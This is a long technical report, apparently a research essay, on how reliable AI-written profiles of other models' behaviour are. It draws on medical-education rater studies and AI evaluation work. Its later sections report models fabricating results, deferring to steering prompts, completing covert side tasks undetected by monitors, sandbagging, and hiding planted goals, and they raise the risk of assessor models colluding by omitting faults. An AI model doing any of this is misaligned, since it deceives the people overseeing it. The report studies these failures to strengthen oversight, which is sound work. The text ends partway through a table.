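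The seed is the easiest of the five to vary. A developer can run the assessor ten times and count how many of the profiles contain each claim. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since a claim that appears in three of them could have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. But they are enough to separate claims the assessor nearly always makes from those it makes only occasionally, which a reader can't do from a single profile.

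Developers can also suppress this variation by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This makes an assessment easier to repeat, but it doesn't make its claims better supported. An assessor that makes a claim in only half of its runs at a normal temperature may make it in every run at zero, and a small change to the prompt might still remove it.

### More assessors or a better question

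If assessors make independent errors, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their combined judgment:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of one narrative and k is the number of narratives. If one narrative has a reliability of 0.40, six together have a reliability of 2.4 / 3, or 0.80. In the Toronto study, a single ranker had a reliability of 0.60. The formula predicts 0.86 for four rankers, which is close to the 0.85 the study found.

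An alternative is to make each judgment more reliable. Weller, Misur and colleagues (2014), in *Can I leave the theatre?*, analyzed 338 occasions on which a supervisor watched a trainee anesthetist handle a case. Supervisors gave the conventional rating and also recorded how closely they would need to supervise the trainee with that case. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took nine assessments on the new scale, compared with 50 on the conventional one. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the new scale raised the reliability of a single assessment from about 0.04 to about 0.21.

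The new scale changed both the wording and the judgment it asked for, although educators sometimes attribute its effect to familiar wording. Anesthetists make the new judgment every working day when they decide whether they can leave the room. The study examined scores, so it can't show that the same change would make prose more reliable.

A larger study suggests that case difficulty also adds noise. In *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance* (2017), Weller, Castanelli and colleagues analyzed 7,808 assessments from Australia and New Zealand. Nine assessments gave a reliability above 0.8, but only after the researchers adjusted each score for how much supervision a trainee at that stage would normally need with such a case.

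Developers could ask an assessor model how much of the session's work a person would have to check before relying on it, rather than how honest the target was. They could then adjust the answers for how much checking other models' work needed on the same task. Whether this makes model-written profiles more reliable is an open question, but a pilot with a few hundred transcripts could answer it.

### When assessors share a mistake

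The Spearman-Brown formula does not hold if assessors tend to make the same errors, as models with similar training may. For example, one assessor's results might have a total variance of 1, with 0.4 from real differences between targets, 0.3 from errors that all the assessors share, and 0.3 from errors that each makes separately.

Suppose each assessor's scores have a variance of 1, with 0.4 from real differences, 0.3 from errors that all the assessors share, and 0.3 from errors separate to each assessor. Any two assessors' scores then correlate at 0.7, because shared errors make them agree just as real differences do. A developer who enters 0.7 into the Spearman-Brown formula for six assessors gets a reliability of 4.2 / 4.5, or 0.93. But averaging the six scores reduces only the separate errors, from 0.3 to 0.05. The average has a variance of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05, or 0.75, so real differences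 account for 53% of it rather than the 93% the developer calculated.

Adding more assessors makes the apparent reliability more misleading. With a thousand assessors, it is almost 1, while the true share can't rise above 57%.

Choosing assessors that make different mistakes helps more. Suppose the six assessors come in pairs from three developers, and the 0.3 of shared error is common only to models from the same developer. Averaging then cuts the shared error to 0.1, and the true share rises to 0.4 / 0.55, or 73%. Comparing correlations also gives the size of the shared error, since assessors from the same developer would correlate at 0.7 and assessors from different developers at only 0.4. If the two correlations are about equal, either there is little error specific to each developer or all the developers' models make the same errors. Distinguishing between these explanations requires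 outside evidence, such as a test log.

Correlations also don't reveal errors that affect every target equally. If all the assessors overlook half of each model's misreports, they can still rank the models correctly and agree with one another, but every rate they report will be half the true rate.

### What agreement among models has shown

The agreement between Anthropic's two investigators in the Opus 4.8 audit supports the audit's ranking of the models. It supports the absolute rates much less, because both investigators could have missed the same things. The agreement is also between scores, so two model-written accounts of Opus 4.8 might still describe different faults. Petri 3.0's judging panel uses models from three developers, so it is better suited to exposing errors that one developer's models share, provided that readers can see each judge's verdict as well as the average.

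The most detailed evidence about written findings comes from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which models looked for mistakes in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test AI systems. For each task, a model compared the instructions, the reference solution and the grading script, and described any contradictions it found. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each audited 50 bioinformatics tasks. Human experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, and the researchers broke the revisions down into 24 separate issues.

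A model's answer was an exact match if it identified the same root cause as the experts, and a partial match if it pointed to the right area without finding the exact problem.

| Who had to find the issue | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches (of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of the five models | 20 | 23 |
| At least two models | 15 | 23 |
| At least three models | 11 | 21 |
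| The best single model | 13 | 23 |

Together, the five models exactly matched 20 issues (83%), while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13 (54%). A majority vote would have kept only 11. Models can therefore disagree a great deal because each notices different real problems, and a developer that keeps only what most of them report will lose many of those problems.

If partial matches count, the advantage of using five models disappears, because Gemini 3.0 Flash alone covered 23 issues. It also reported 114 findings, the most of any model. Agreement between written findings therefore depends heavily on how closely two descriptions have to match. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure for prose should also publish the matching rule and a few borderline examples.

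Some of the differences were between developers. The two Claude models reported 30 problems with random variation in results, GPT-5.4 reported six, and the two Gemini models reported none. Only GPT-5.4 reported that a grader was biased toward one way of solving a task, which it did seven times. Tu and colleagues don't establish how many of these reports were correct. But the pattern suggests that, at least for this kind of fault, a second Claude model would add less to an audit by Opus 4.6 than a model from another developer would.

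The study provides little evidence about how much a model's findings vary between runs. Tu and colleagues set the temperature to zero for three of the models, and they ran the two Gemini models, which don't support that setting, only once. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore be differences between runs. If Opus 4.6 had a 54% chance of finding each issue on any run, independently of its earlier runs, two runs would find 79% of them, and the case for using other models would be weaker. If it found the same 13 issues every time, more runs would find nothing new. Repeating each audit five times would settle this and would cost about $70, since one audit with all five models cost less than $15.

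### Judging the procedure instead

Some medical educators doubt that a high reliability coefficient is the right goal. Sherbino describes an editorial in which Brian Hodges argues that the pursuit of reliability led educators to break competence into ever smaller pieces and made exams less like real work. Hodges thinks competence depends on context and is partly a matter of subjective, collective judgment, and that educators should look for kinds of rigor that suit this.

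In 2005, Erik Driessen and colleagues proposed judging the procedure for assessing student portfolios by the standards of qualitative research. They worried that stricter criteria would raise agreement between assessors by removing the variety that makes portfolios useful. Under their procedure, a mentor who has followed the student all year recommends a grade and discusses it with the student. A member of the assessment committee reviews the recommendation, and the full committee takes up any unresolved disagreement. Everyone leaves a record that an outside auditor can examine.

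The psychometric reply is that reliability can be calculated even for a portfolio of different types of assessment. *The reliability of a portfolio* (2022) calculated how many workplace assessments of different types a trainee needs. With every assessment weighted equally, 12 gave a reliability of 0.7, which the researchers considered acceptable for interim decisions, and 20 gave the 0.8 they wanted for final ones. With the best mix and weights, nine were enough for interim decisions and 15 for final ones.

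A reliability of 0.8 doesn't show that anyone looked into a conflict between two supervisors, and a careful record of how a committee resolved the conflict doesn't show that another committee would have reached the same result. Medical schools rarely have the resources to check this by convening two committees for every student. A developer that uses models for most of the steps can run the whole procedure twice, including following up on disagreements, and compare the final profiles. This would measure the procedure's reliability without requiring individual assessors to agree.

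### When disagreement belongs in the report

Averaging makes sense when assessors differ by chance. If the same assessor describes the target as "very careful" in one run and "fairly careful" in the next, readers lose nothing when the developer combines the two. But some differences persist across repeated runs, and these usually have a cause worth knowing.

Independent assessments may disagree because the assessors saw different things. In *Who writes what?* (2012), White and Sharma analyzed almost 3,000 comments on medical students from surgeons, anesthesiologists, residents, nurses, patients, fellow students and an administrator. Only patients commented on how well students listened and explained, and only operating-room nurses commented on sterile technique. Patients wrote nothing about teamwork. A low correlation between the nurses' and the patients' comments would therefore be no reason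 to distrust either group. Similarly, an assessor that reads the target's reasoning and one that reads only its messages to users may both be right even if they describe the target differently.

Assessors who see the same behavior may also weigh it differently. One of the profiles in the study by Regehr and colleagues, resident K, is calm in a crisis and popular with patients, but micromanages junior colleagues and treats other staff as employees. Two of the 14 physicians ranked K third out of 16, and another ranked K fourteenth. K's average rank would be a little above the middle, and a program director could not learn about the problem from it. If she read a description of both sides, she would know to be careful about putting K in charge of a team.

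Sometimes a single observation should outweigh the rest. In *Discriminating Features of Narrative Evaluations of Communication Skills During an OSCE*, a study of pharmacy students' practical exams in Qatar, one remark about patient safety appeared to decide an assessor's overall judgment. Similarly, if one of six assessor models reports that the target deleted a user's backups, someone has to check the transcript rather than go with the majority.

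The target itself may be inconsistent. In the running example, the target misreported its work mostly when the tests were slow. An assessor that read mostly sessions with slow tests could fairly write "often misreports", and one that read the other sessions could fairly write "almost never". A compromise such as "occasionally" would describe neither kind of session.

A developer can run each assessor several times to find out which differences persist. Suppose assessor A mentions a fault in nine of ten runs and assessor B in one of ten. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so a person should check the transcripts that A cites. If the fault is there, it belongs in the profile, with a note that B usually misses it. Otherwise, the developer has found a weakness in A. Following up disagreements can be quick. In the benchmark study, Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through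 all 272 findings that matched none of the experts' issues. They picked out 24 as strong possible errors, which came to five distinct problems after they removed duplicates.

Where the transcripts don't settle a disagreement, the profile should give both readings and identify who holds each. An entry might read: "Four of six assessors call the target's progress reports honest. Two call them misleading, because the reports leave out failed attempts. All six agree on what the reports contain." Readers can then decide whether an omitted failure matters for their purpose, which they couldn't do from an average honesty score.

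## Finding and reducing bias in the assessor

Bias is error that repetition does not remove. When an assessor's account of the same transcripts varies from run to run, a developer can run it more often and combine the results, but if it makes the same mistake every time, more runs only make the mistake look well supported.

An assessor that rates honesty from 0 to 10 might give ratings that are 0.5 points too high on average. If the error is the same for every model, the assessor's ranking of the models still holds. But if it inflates only the ratings of models from its own developer, comparisons between developers will be wrong.

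### What human raters get wrong

A supervisor who likes one thing about a trainee may think better of everything else about her, which educators call the halo effect. Leniency, the habit of judging everyone too kindly, is hard to prove without an independent measure of the trainees' skill.

Developers can test for a halo effect directly by editing a transcript. If the target deletes a file without permission, the assessor should report the deletion equally often whether or not the target was charming beforehand.

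Bias can also depend on who the trainee is. Klein and colleagues looked for differences by gender and by race and ethnicity in their 3,383 evaluations from six internal medicine programs. Physicians who did not see names or gendered pronouns rated the comments' tone on a seven-point scale and their specificity on a four-point scale. The analysis adjusted for the numerical ratings on the same forms and other factors.

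Comments about women were slightly more positive than comments about men (by 0.06 points) and slightly less specific (by 0.07). The odds of receiving a highly specific comment were 29% lower for women. The gaps were clearest early in training, when specific advice is probably most useful to residents. Because the analysis adjusted for ratings, it could understate any bias that affects both ratings and comments.

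Klein and colleagues found no significant difference by the resident's race and ethnicity or by the supervisor's gender, but only 447 of the evaluations concerned residents from groups underrepresented in medicine. The estimated difference in tone for these residents was −0.05 points (p = 0.26), which implies a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.04. The data are therefore compatible with no gap or with a gap twice as large as the one for gender.

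Comparing tone alone would have suggested that these comments slightly favored women. A comparison of tone could also miss bias in model-written profiles if an assessor praises one developer's models in general terms but supports its praise of another's with examples. A check for bias should therefore compare specificity as well as tone.

Educators also disagree about learner handover, the practice of telling a new supervisor how a trainee performed earlier. This information helps the supervisor decide what to teach, but she may then see what it led her to expect. A study can isolate this effect by randomly assigning supervisors to read a favorable report, an unfavorable report or no report before they all watch the same recorded encounter. Any systematic difference between the groups' assessments must come from the reports. The study has to compare comments as well as scores, because a supervisor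 who has read about poor communication may write more about communication without changing her score.

### Judges that prefer their own work

How often a judge model picks its own answer is a poor measure of self-preference, because its answer may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this objection to early studies, which could label a strong model biased for correctly preferring its answers to a much weaker model's.

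*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures models' bias toward their own answers by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without model names. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is two places.

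All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but most of that was justified, since the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answers in only 30% of comparisons but still ranked them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

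Ansari and colleagues have not yet compared the rankings with physicians' judgments, so a particular judge could be right about its own answer and the others wrong. But the judges can't all be right about their own answers. The ranks in a list of eight average 4.5, and a bias of 1.22 places means that judges ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average. As a group, the judges therefore placed their own work about one place too high, whatever physicians eventually conclude.

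The choice of measure can change whether an assessor appears to favor its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of the competition. Terra may score everything strictly, but a developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it was biased against itself.

Self-preference may arise partly because judges score familiar text higher. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), tested this by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Some self-preference remained, especially on a coding benchmark. It was stronger for outputs that the judge could identify as its own, which suggests that recognition also contributes.

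### Errors that run in the family

Using a sibling of the target model as judge, instead of the target itself, may not reduce bias much. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling's answers.

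The two averages allow a rough estimate of how strongly an author and its sibling each favor the author's answer. Let x be the number of places by which the author ranks its own answer above the average rank from other families, and let y be the number of places by which the sibling ranks that answer above the same average. Then (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The earlier figure of 1.22 compares the author with seven other judges, one of which is the sibling, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving the equations gives an x of about 1.4 and a y of about 1.2, so the sibling's preference would be nearly as strong as the author's. With only two models per family, the pattern could easily differ between developers.

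Judges that work with images show a similar bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models. One older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, tended to favor its successors. That is worrying because Anthropic often uses an older Claude model to assess a newer one. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 as the judge and as one of two investigators. The other was a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards.

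A judge model may share blind spots with models that were trained similarly. This is separate from favoring those models, because the judge would overlook the same omission by a rival's model.

### What a label-swap test can detect

Anthropic regularly tests its judges for favoritism. A small model that isn't among the judges produces transcripts of its work on tasks, in some of which it does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. The judge rates how safe the behavior is in the same transcripts under two labels, one attributing them to Claude and the other to another developer's model. Any consistent difference in ratings comes from the label.

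The table gives results from three system cards.

| Judge | Extra points for the Claude label (out of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Under 0.2 |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Under 0.1, not statistically significant |
| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

Anthropic found more favoritism in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran four versions of the test, varying whether the prompt included this reminder and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The 0.1-point bias found for Mythos 5.1 is the first clear bias since Opus 4.7, but it is unlikely to change many verdicts.

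Anthropic uses these results to defend using Claude models as judges. For example, Opus 4.7 scored how well four Claude models followed Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all 15 measures. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases, but doesn't think this affected the result much, and cites the label test. It also acknowledges that a model may score well because it reasons the way its grader does.

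Opus 4.8 showed zero bias in that test, but the grader was Opus 4.7, which had the largest bias in the table. Anthropic is still probably right that favoritism toward the Claude name doesn't explain the ranking, because all four models were Claude models and a bonus for the name would have raised their scores about equally.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi passes on the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. In a second post, thezvi asks how anyone can trust the evaluation if Claude is always evaluating Claude.

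A label test can't answer that question because it changes only the name. If the judge favors Claude's way of working, or misses a kind of fault common in Claude models, it will do so under both labels, and the effect will cancel out when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

For example, a developer might take 200 transcripts, each with one fault that people have already identified. The assessor writes two accounts of each transcript in separate sessions, once with the transcript labeled as its own developer's and once with it labeled as a rival's. Someone then checks whether each account mentions the fault.

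| | Mentioned under the rival's label | Missed under the rival's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Mentioned under its own label** | 138 | 2 |
| **Missed under its own label** | 12 | 48 |

The assessor mentions 75% of the faults under the rival's label and 70% under its own. Chance alone will make some accounts differ, but the differences should go each way about equally often. If the label made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so this assessor probably favors its own developer.

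The bigger problem is the 48 faults that the assessor missed under both labels. If people hadn't identified the faults in advance, the developer would know only about the 152 that the assessor mentioned at least once, and would calculate that the assessor misses 8% of faults under its own label instead of the true 30%.

Ansari and colleagues found that a model can pass a label test and still rank its own work too high. In a subset of 200 questions, they told the judges which model had written each answer, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. For Opus 5 it fell from 0.98 to 0.88, so a test of the label alone would have suggested a slight bias against itself. However, ranking medical answers is a different task from rating unsafe behavior, and Opus 5's scores for its own answers were almost identical to other judges' scores.

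Comparing judges on the same unlabeled answer reveals that kind of preference, but not faults that all the judges overlook. To find those, the developer needs transcripts with faults that have been established independently, either by people or from logs.

### Earlier reports, commissioners and good prose

An assessor that reads an earlier profile before writing its own may anchor on it, staying too close to the earlier conclusions. A developer can measure this with the handover design, in which the assessor reads the same transcripts with a favorable earlier report, an unfavorable one or none. The reports should include an invented fault to reveal copying, because an assessor that repeats a true finding may have confirmed it for itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier research on biases that include a related weakness, the bandwagon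 effect, or following a majority opinion.

Deference to the commissioner is harder to notice because the commissioner usually writes the assessor's instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it believed to be false when its system prompt steered it that way. For example, it would write that the moon landing was faked after recognizing in its reasoning that this was untrue and deciding that the request was low-harm.

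An assessor could treat "be constructive" or "the release is on Friday" as a mild request for a false profile, even though no serious developer would ask for one outright. A developer can test for this by changing only the stated commissioner, from the company to a regulator to a rival, and counting how many known faults the assessor mentions in each case. An assessor may also defer to the target when it reads the target's reasoning, as some AI analysts did when they adopted the agents' viewpoint in the Hugging Face investigation.

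Assessors may also reward the way an answer is written, including its length. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher, and in the simulated consultations with one up to three places higher. This alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may contain more useful detail. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions, where useful detail can't explain the scores.

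Some targets write better progress reports than others, which can bias their profiles. To test for this, a developer can have another model rewrite a target's messages in clumsier prose while leaving every action and tool result unchanged. If the assessor then judges the target less honest, writing style is affecting its assessment.

### An assessor that knows and doesn't tell

An assessor could also recognize a fault and deliberately leave it out, perhaps to protect a related model, whereas the biases described so far could all arise without intent to mislead. Anthropic calls this a collusion risk and gives it as a reason for the label test.

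Some evidence suggests that models knowingly misreport things. Researchers at Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and applied it mostly to an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts, the model seemed to consider a caveat important but omitted it from its answer. In another, it compared two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code in that session. The tool's output described the passage as fabricated. Monitoring had already flagged most of these transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common the behavior is. The translations may also be imperfect.

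Other tests measure whether a model could avoid detection. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a software task along with a harmful side task, while Opus 4.8 monitored everything it did and wrote. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task without raising suspicion in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without. Because the model was following instructions, these figures measure its ability to do this rather than its inclination. Still, leaving a sentence out of a profile is probably easier to hide than weakening a firewall, because the omission leaves no action for a monitor to find.

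A label test offers limited protection against such an assessor. If the assessor recognizes the test, it can rate both versions alike and show favoritism only in real assessments.

### Remedies and their limits

Hiding the target's identity takes little effort and prevents favoritism toward a name, but in the medical study most of the self-preference was present even without names. A developer could also have a third model paraphrase the target's messages to remove their style. But paraphrasing can remove evidence too, for example by turning an evasive sentence into a clear one. If the assessor reads paraphrases, it should cite the original messages, and someone should check that each fault it reports appears there.

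Swapping labels can reduce bias as well as detect it. If the assessor writes one account under each label, the developer can keep every fault that appears in either account and check it against the transcript. In the worked example, this would recover the 12 faults that the assessor mentioned only under the rival's label, but none of the 48 that it missed under both labels.

Withholding earlier verdicts prevents anchoring, and Anthropic asked the model that reviewed its Mythos 5.1 assessment to avoid discussion of previous reviews. But this also deprives the assessor of useful leads. A sensible compromise is to have the assessor write a first account without the earlier profile, then show it the profile and record every change, so readers can see which findings it reached on its own.

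The most direct remedy for family bias is to use assessors from other developers, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that span several families. They note that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, and the two GPT judges had the largest biases in their study. A rival's model has its own preferences, so when the developer compares models, no judge should come from the same family as any of them. Different developers may also train on similar text and reward similar habits, which would give their models some of the same blind spots. A company may also be unwilling to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

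A developer can also assign one assessor to argue against the draft profile. If the draft calls the target honest, the opponent looks for the strongest evidence that it isn't. This counters deference, because the commissioner has now asked for disagreement. However, a capable model can make a case against almost anything, and the better writer may sway readers. Repeating the exercise on a model with a well-established clean record would show how damning a case the opponent can make when there is little to find. An opponent from the same model family may also overlook the same faults as the original assessor.

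Finally, people can read a random sample of the transcripts, including ones the assessor didn't flag. When Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts and a researcher reviewed the 20 with the most suspicious scores. One contained real sandbagging-related behavior. Nobody checked the other 980 or so for behavior the grader had missed.

Reading a random 100 of those would help, but even if the researcher found no missed cases among them, the rest could still contain nearly 30 (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

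## Testing a profile against known and future behavior

A profile describes dispositions, so it has implications for sessions that nobody has run yet. If a target misreports its work mostly when tests are slow, a reader who knows this should be able to forecast where misreports will occur in a new batch of tasks. The strongest test of a profile is whether a reader who has only the profile forecasts the target's behavior better than a reader without it. A claim audit can't show this, because it compares the profile with sessions the assessor has already read.

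Forecasting tests need a lot of new behavior. Developers can also test an assessor on known behavior, either by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the assessor finds it, or by giving the assessor human-labeled transcripts.

### Matching a card to its model

An early attempt came from Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short accounts, or cards, of how other models handled particular topics, such as high school physics or requests to accept a less honest set of goals. Each card had about ten entries, which Sonnet built up in steps:

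1. Sonnet reads a few questions with the model's answers and drafts a card.
2. It reads a few more and writes a fresh summary of those.
3. If the card and the summary fit within a length limit, it joins them. Otherwise it merges them into one shorter card.
4. It repeats this with new questions.

When Sonnet read all the answers at once instead, its cards were more general and usually did worse in the tests.

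In the main test, Llama 3.1 405B received two models' answers to the same three questions, along with both models' cards, and had to match each card to the right model's answers. Random guessing would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues compared the cards with two simpler methods. In one, they replaced each card with a few sample answers, usually four. In the other, they used only the models' overall scores and assumed that the model with the higher score had also done better on these three questions.

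| Topic | With cards | With sample answers | With overall scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven academic topics (average) | 69% | 63% | 67% |
| Accepting less helpful or honest goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | Not tested |

On the academic topics, ten prose entries improved accuracy by only about two percentage points over a single score. On the two risk topics, the cards were much better than scores, but a few raw answers were better than the cards.

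Style probably explains part of this. Some models often repeat phrases such as "As an AI language model", and a guesser can match those phrases without learning anything about dispositions. The researchers therefore paraphrased the academic answers and cut the risk answers down to the chosen option. Guessers were then most accurate with the cards, and accuracy with the sample answers fell much more. A matching test should remove style in this way first, because otherwise a profile that recorded only a model's stock phrases could pass.

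To measure faithfulness, a judge model read pairs of cards and picked the better model from each pair. The researchers used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each model, the kind of rating that ranks chess players by their game results. They calculated a second set from the models' actual answers. The ratings from the cards matched the second set more closely than did ratings from sample answers or from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote. But this only shows that the cards put the models in roughly the right order. The cards could get every detail wrong and still do well if Sonnet praised strong models more than weak ones.

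Eighteen volunteers also rated the cards' relevance, informativeness and clarity, and their 230 ratings averaged above 4 out of 5. Each volunteer saw one question, one answer and the relevant part of the card, so the ratings show little about whether the rest of the card was true. Models given the same rating instructions agreed with the volunteers only weakly to moderately.

One example in the paper is closer to a forecast. According to its card, Llama 3 8B "struggles with combinatorial concepts". When asked how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits, a question Sonnet had not seen, Llama answered 1,716 instead of 8,788. A reader of the card could have expected that mistake, but one well-chosen example doesn't show how often such expectations are correct.

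### What a profile has to beat

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested forecasts directly. They ran nine behavioral evaluations on nine models, three of them in two versions, and divided each evaluation into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and they measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. A forecaster then predicted the rate for each condition and was scored by the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

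| Forecaster | Information | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same rates and the target's name | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | Nothing about the target | 0.53 |

As an assessor, Sonnet 4 predicted the targets' behavior better than the targets did themselves, but averaging the behavior of other models worked nearly twice as well. If most models give in more readily on law than on chemistry, including this pattern in the target's profile is accurate but doesn't help readers distinguish the target from other models.

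Blandfort and Pawar also estimate how much there is to learn about a particular model. If r is the correlation between the target's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, then the share of reliable variation that is specific to the target is about 1 − (r/c)². For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. In the study, it ranged from about 4% for general capability to about 97% for policy violations by agents. A good profile would be most valuable for predicting these violations, but Sonnet 4 did poorly, with correlations of −0.12 and 0.22 on the two evaluations that measured them.

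These correlations measure only whether a forecaster can tell which conditions are worse for a given target. A profile could report that the target gives in twice as often as other models in every subject, which an average of those models could not show, but knowing this would not raise the forecaster's correlation. A fair test should therefore score the predicted rates as well as their order.

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) examines profiles of people that researchers give to a language model to simulate their choices in economic games. Some descriptions made the simulation less accurate even though the record supported them. Profiles based on one kind of game sometimes increased the error in another. The best profiles described a single feature and scored higher than general-purpose personas. An assessor could likewise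 test the claims in a profile one at a time and drop those that don't improve forecasts.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

A profile can predict a model's behavior in ordinary sessions well and still omit a disposition that the model rarely shows. To test for such omissions, researchers train a particular behavior into a model and ask an assessor to find it without saying what it is.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports tests of three such assessors from 2025. One investigated a model with a goal it had learned to keep secret. The assessor found the goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 75% of the time, so the copies may tend to fail in the same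 way, or it may be hard to pick out the right answer from many wrong ones. Three of four human teams had earlier found the same goal.

Another of Anthropic's agents wrote tests for a behavior that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs the tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. This job is easier because the agent knows what to look for. The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations with each target and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. A commenter on the post objected that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviors, sabotaging research and writing code that only appears to pass its tests.

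Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of 56 targets. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and combined 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to hide them. One behavior is a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The test has four steps:

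1. The researchers plant the behavior by training the target either on 6,000 conversations, half of which show it, or on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model behaved this way.
2. Many targets then confess when someone asks. The researchers collect confessions, have another model rewrite them, and train the target on the rewritten versions. For the harder targets, they also penalize the original confessions.
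3. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates. It knows that the target has a planted behavior but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses.
4. Another model checks whether any of the ten guesses is right. Haiku gets 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools.

Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the target, and in 58% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text. How the researchers built the target mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, Haiku succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of targets and 22% on the hardest.

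An attempt can succeed with nine wrong guesses, because the scoring doesn't penalize them. If each successful attempt with chat alone contained one correct guess, about 96% of all guesses named something the researchers hadn't planted. Some of those guesses may be true, since Llama had quirks before anyone trained it further. To count false findings properly, researchers would need some targets with nothing planted and a list of the quirks the base model already had.

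AuditBench also shows that a written account can mislead the model that reads it. One tool gave Haiku summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, the automated auditing tool, had held with the target. Overall success fell to 30.9%. Haiku found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without the summaries, but found a behavior about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. With the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often. In half of the attempts with summaries, it followed up ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised by itself. One set of summaries explicitly described a target growing increasingly enthusiastic, but Haiku took this for sycophancy and missed the planted behavior.

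### Models that report on themselves

Developers can train the target to describe its own faults instead of having an investigator look for them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of one model, each with a different planted behavior. The researchers train a small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behavior, then apply it to copies not used in the training.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) extended this method to faults that nobody had deliberately planted. The researchers downloaded 213 versions of two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, that others had fine-tuned for their own purposes. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they gave each version 1,523 safety test prompts and measured how its answers differed from the original model's.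 They then trained an add-on that lets a model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

The table shows how often the answers were correct for models that the add-on had not seen in training.

| Source of the answer | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
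| The model without an add-on | 13% | 29% | 22% | 32% |
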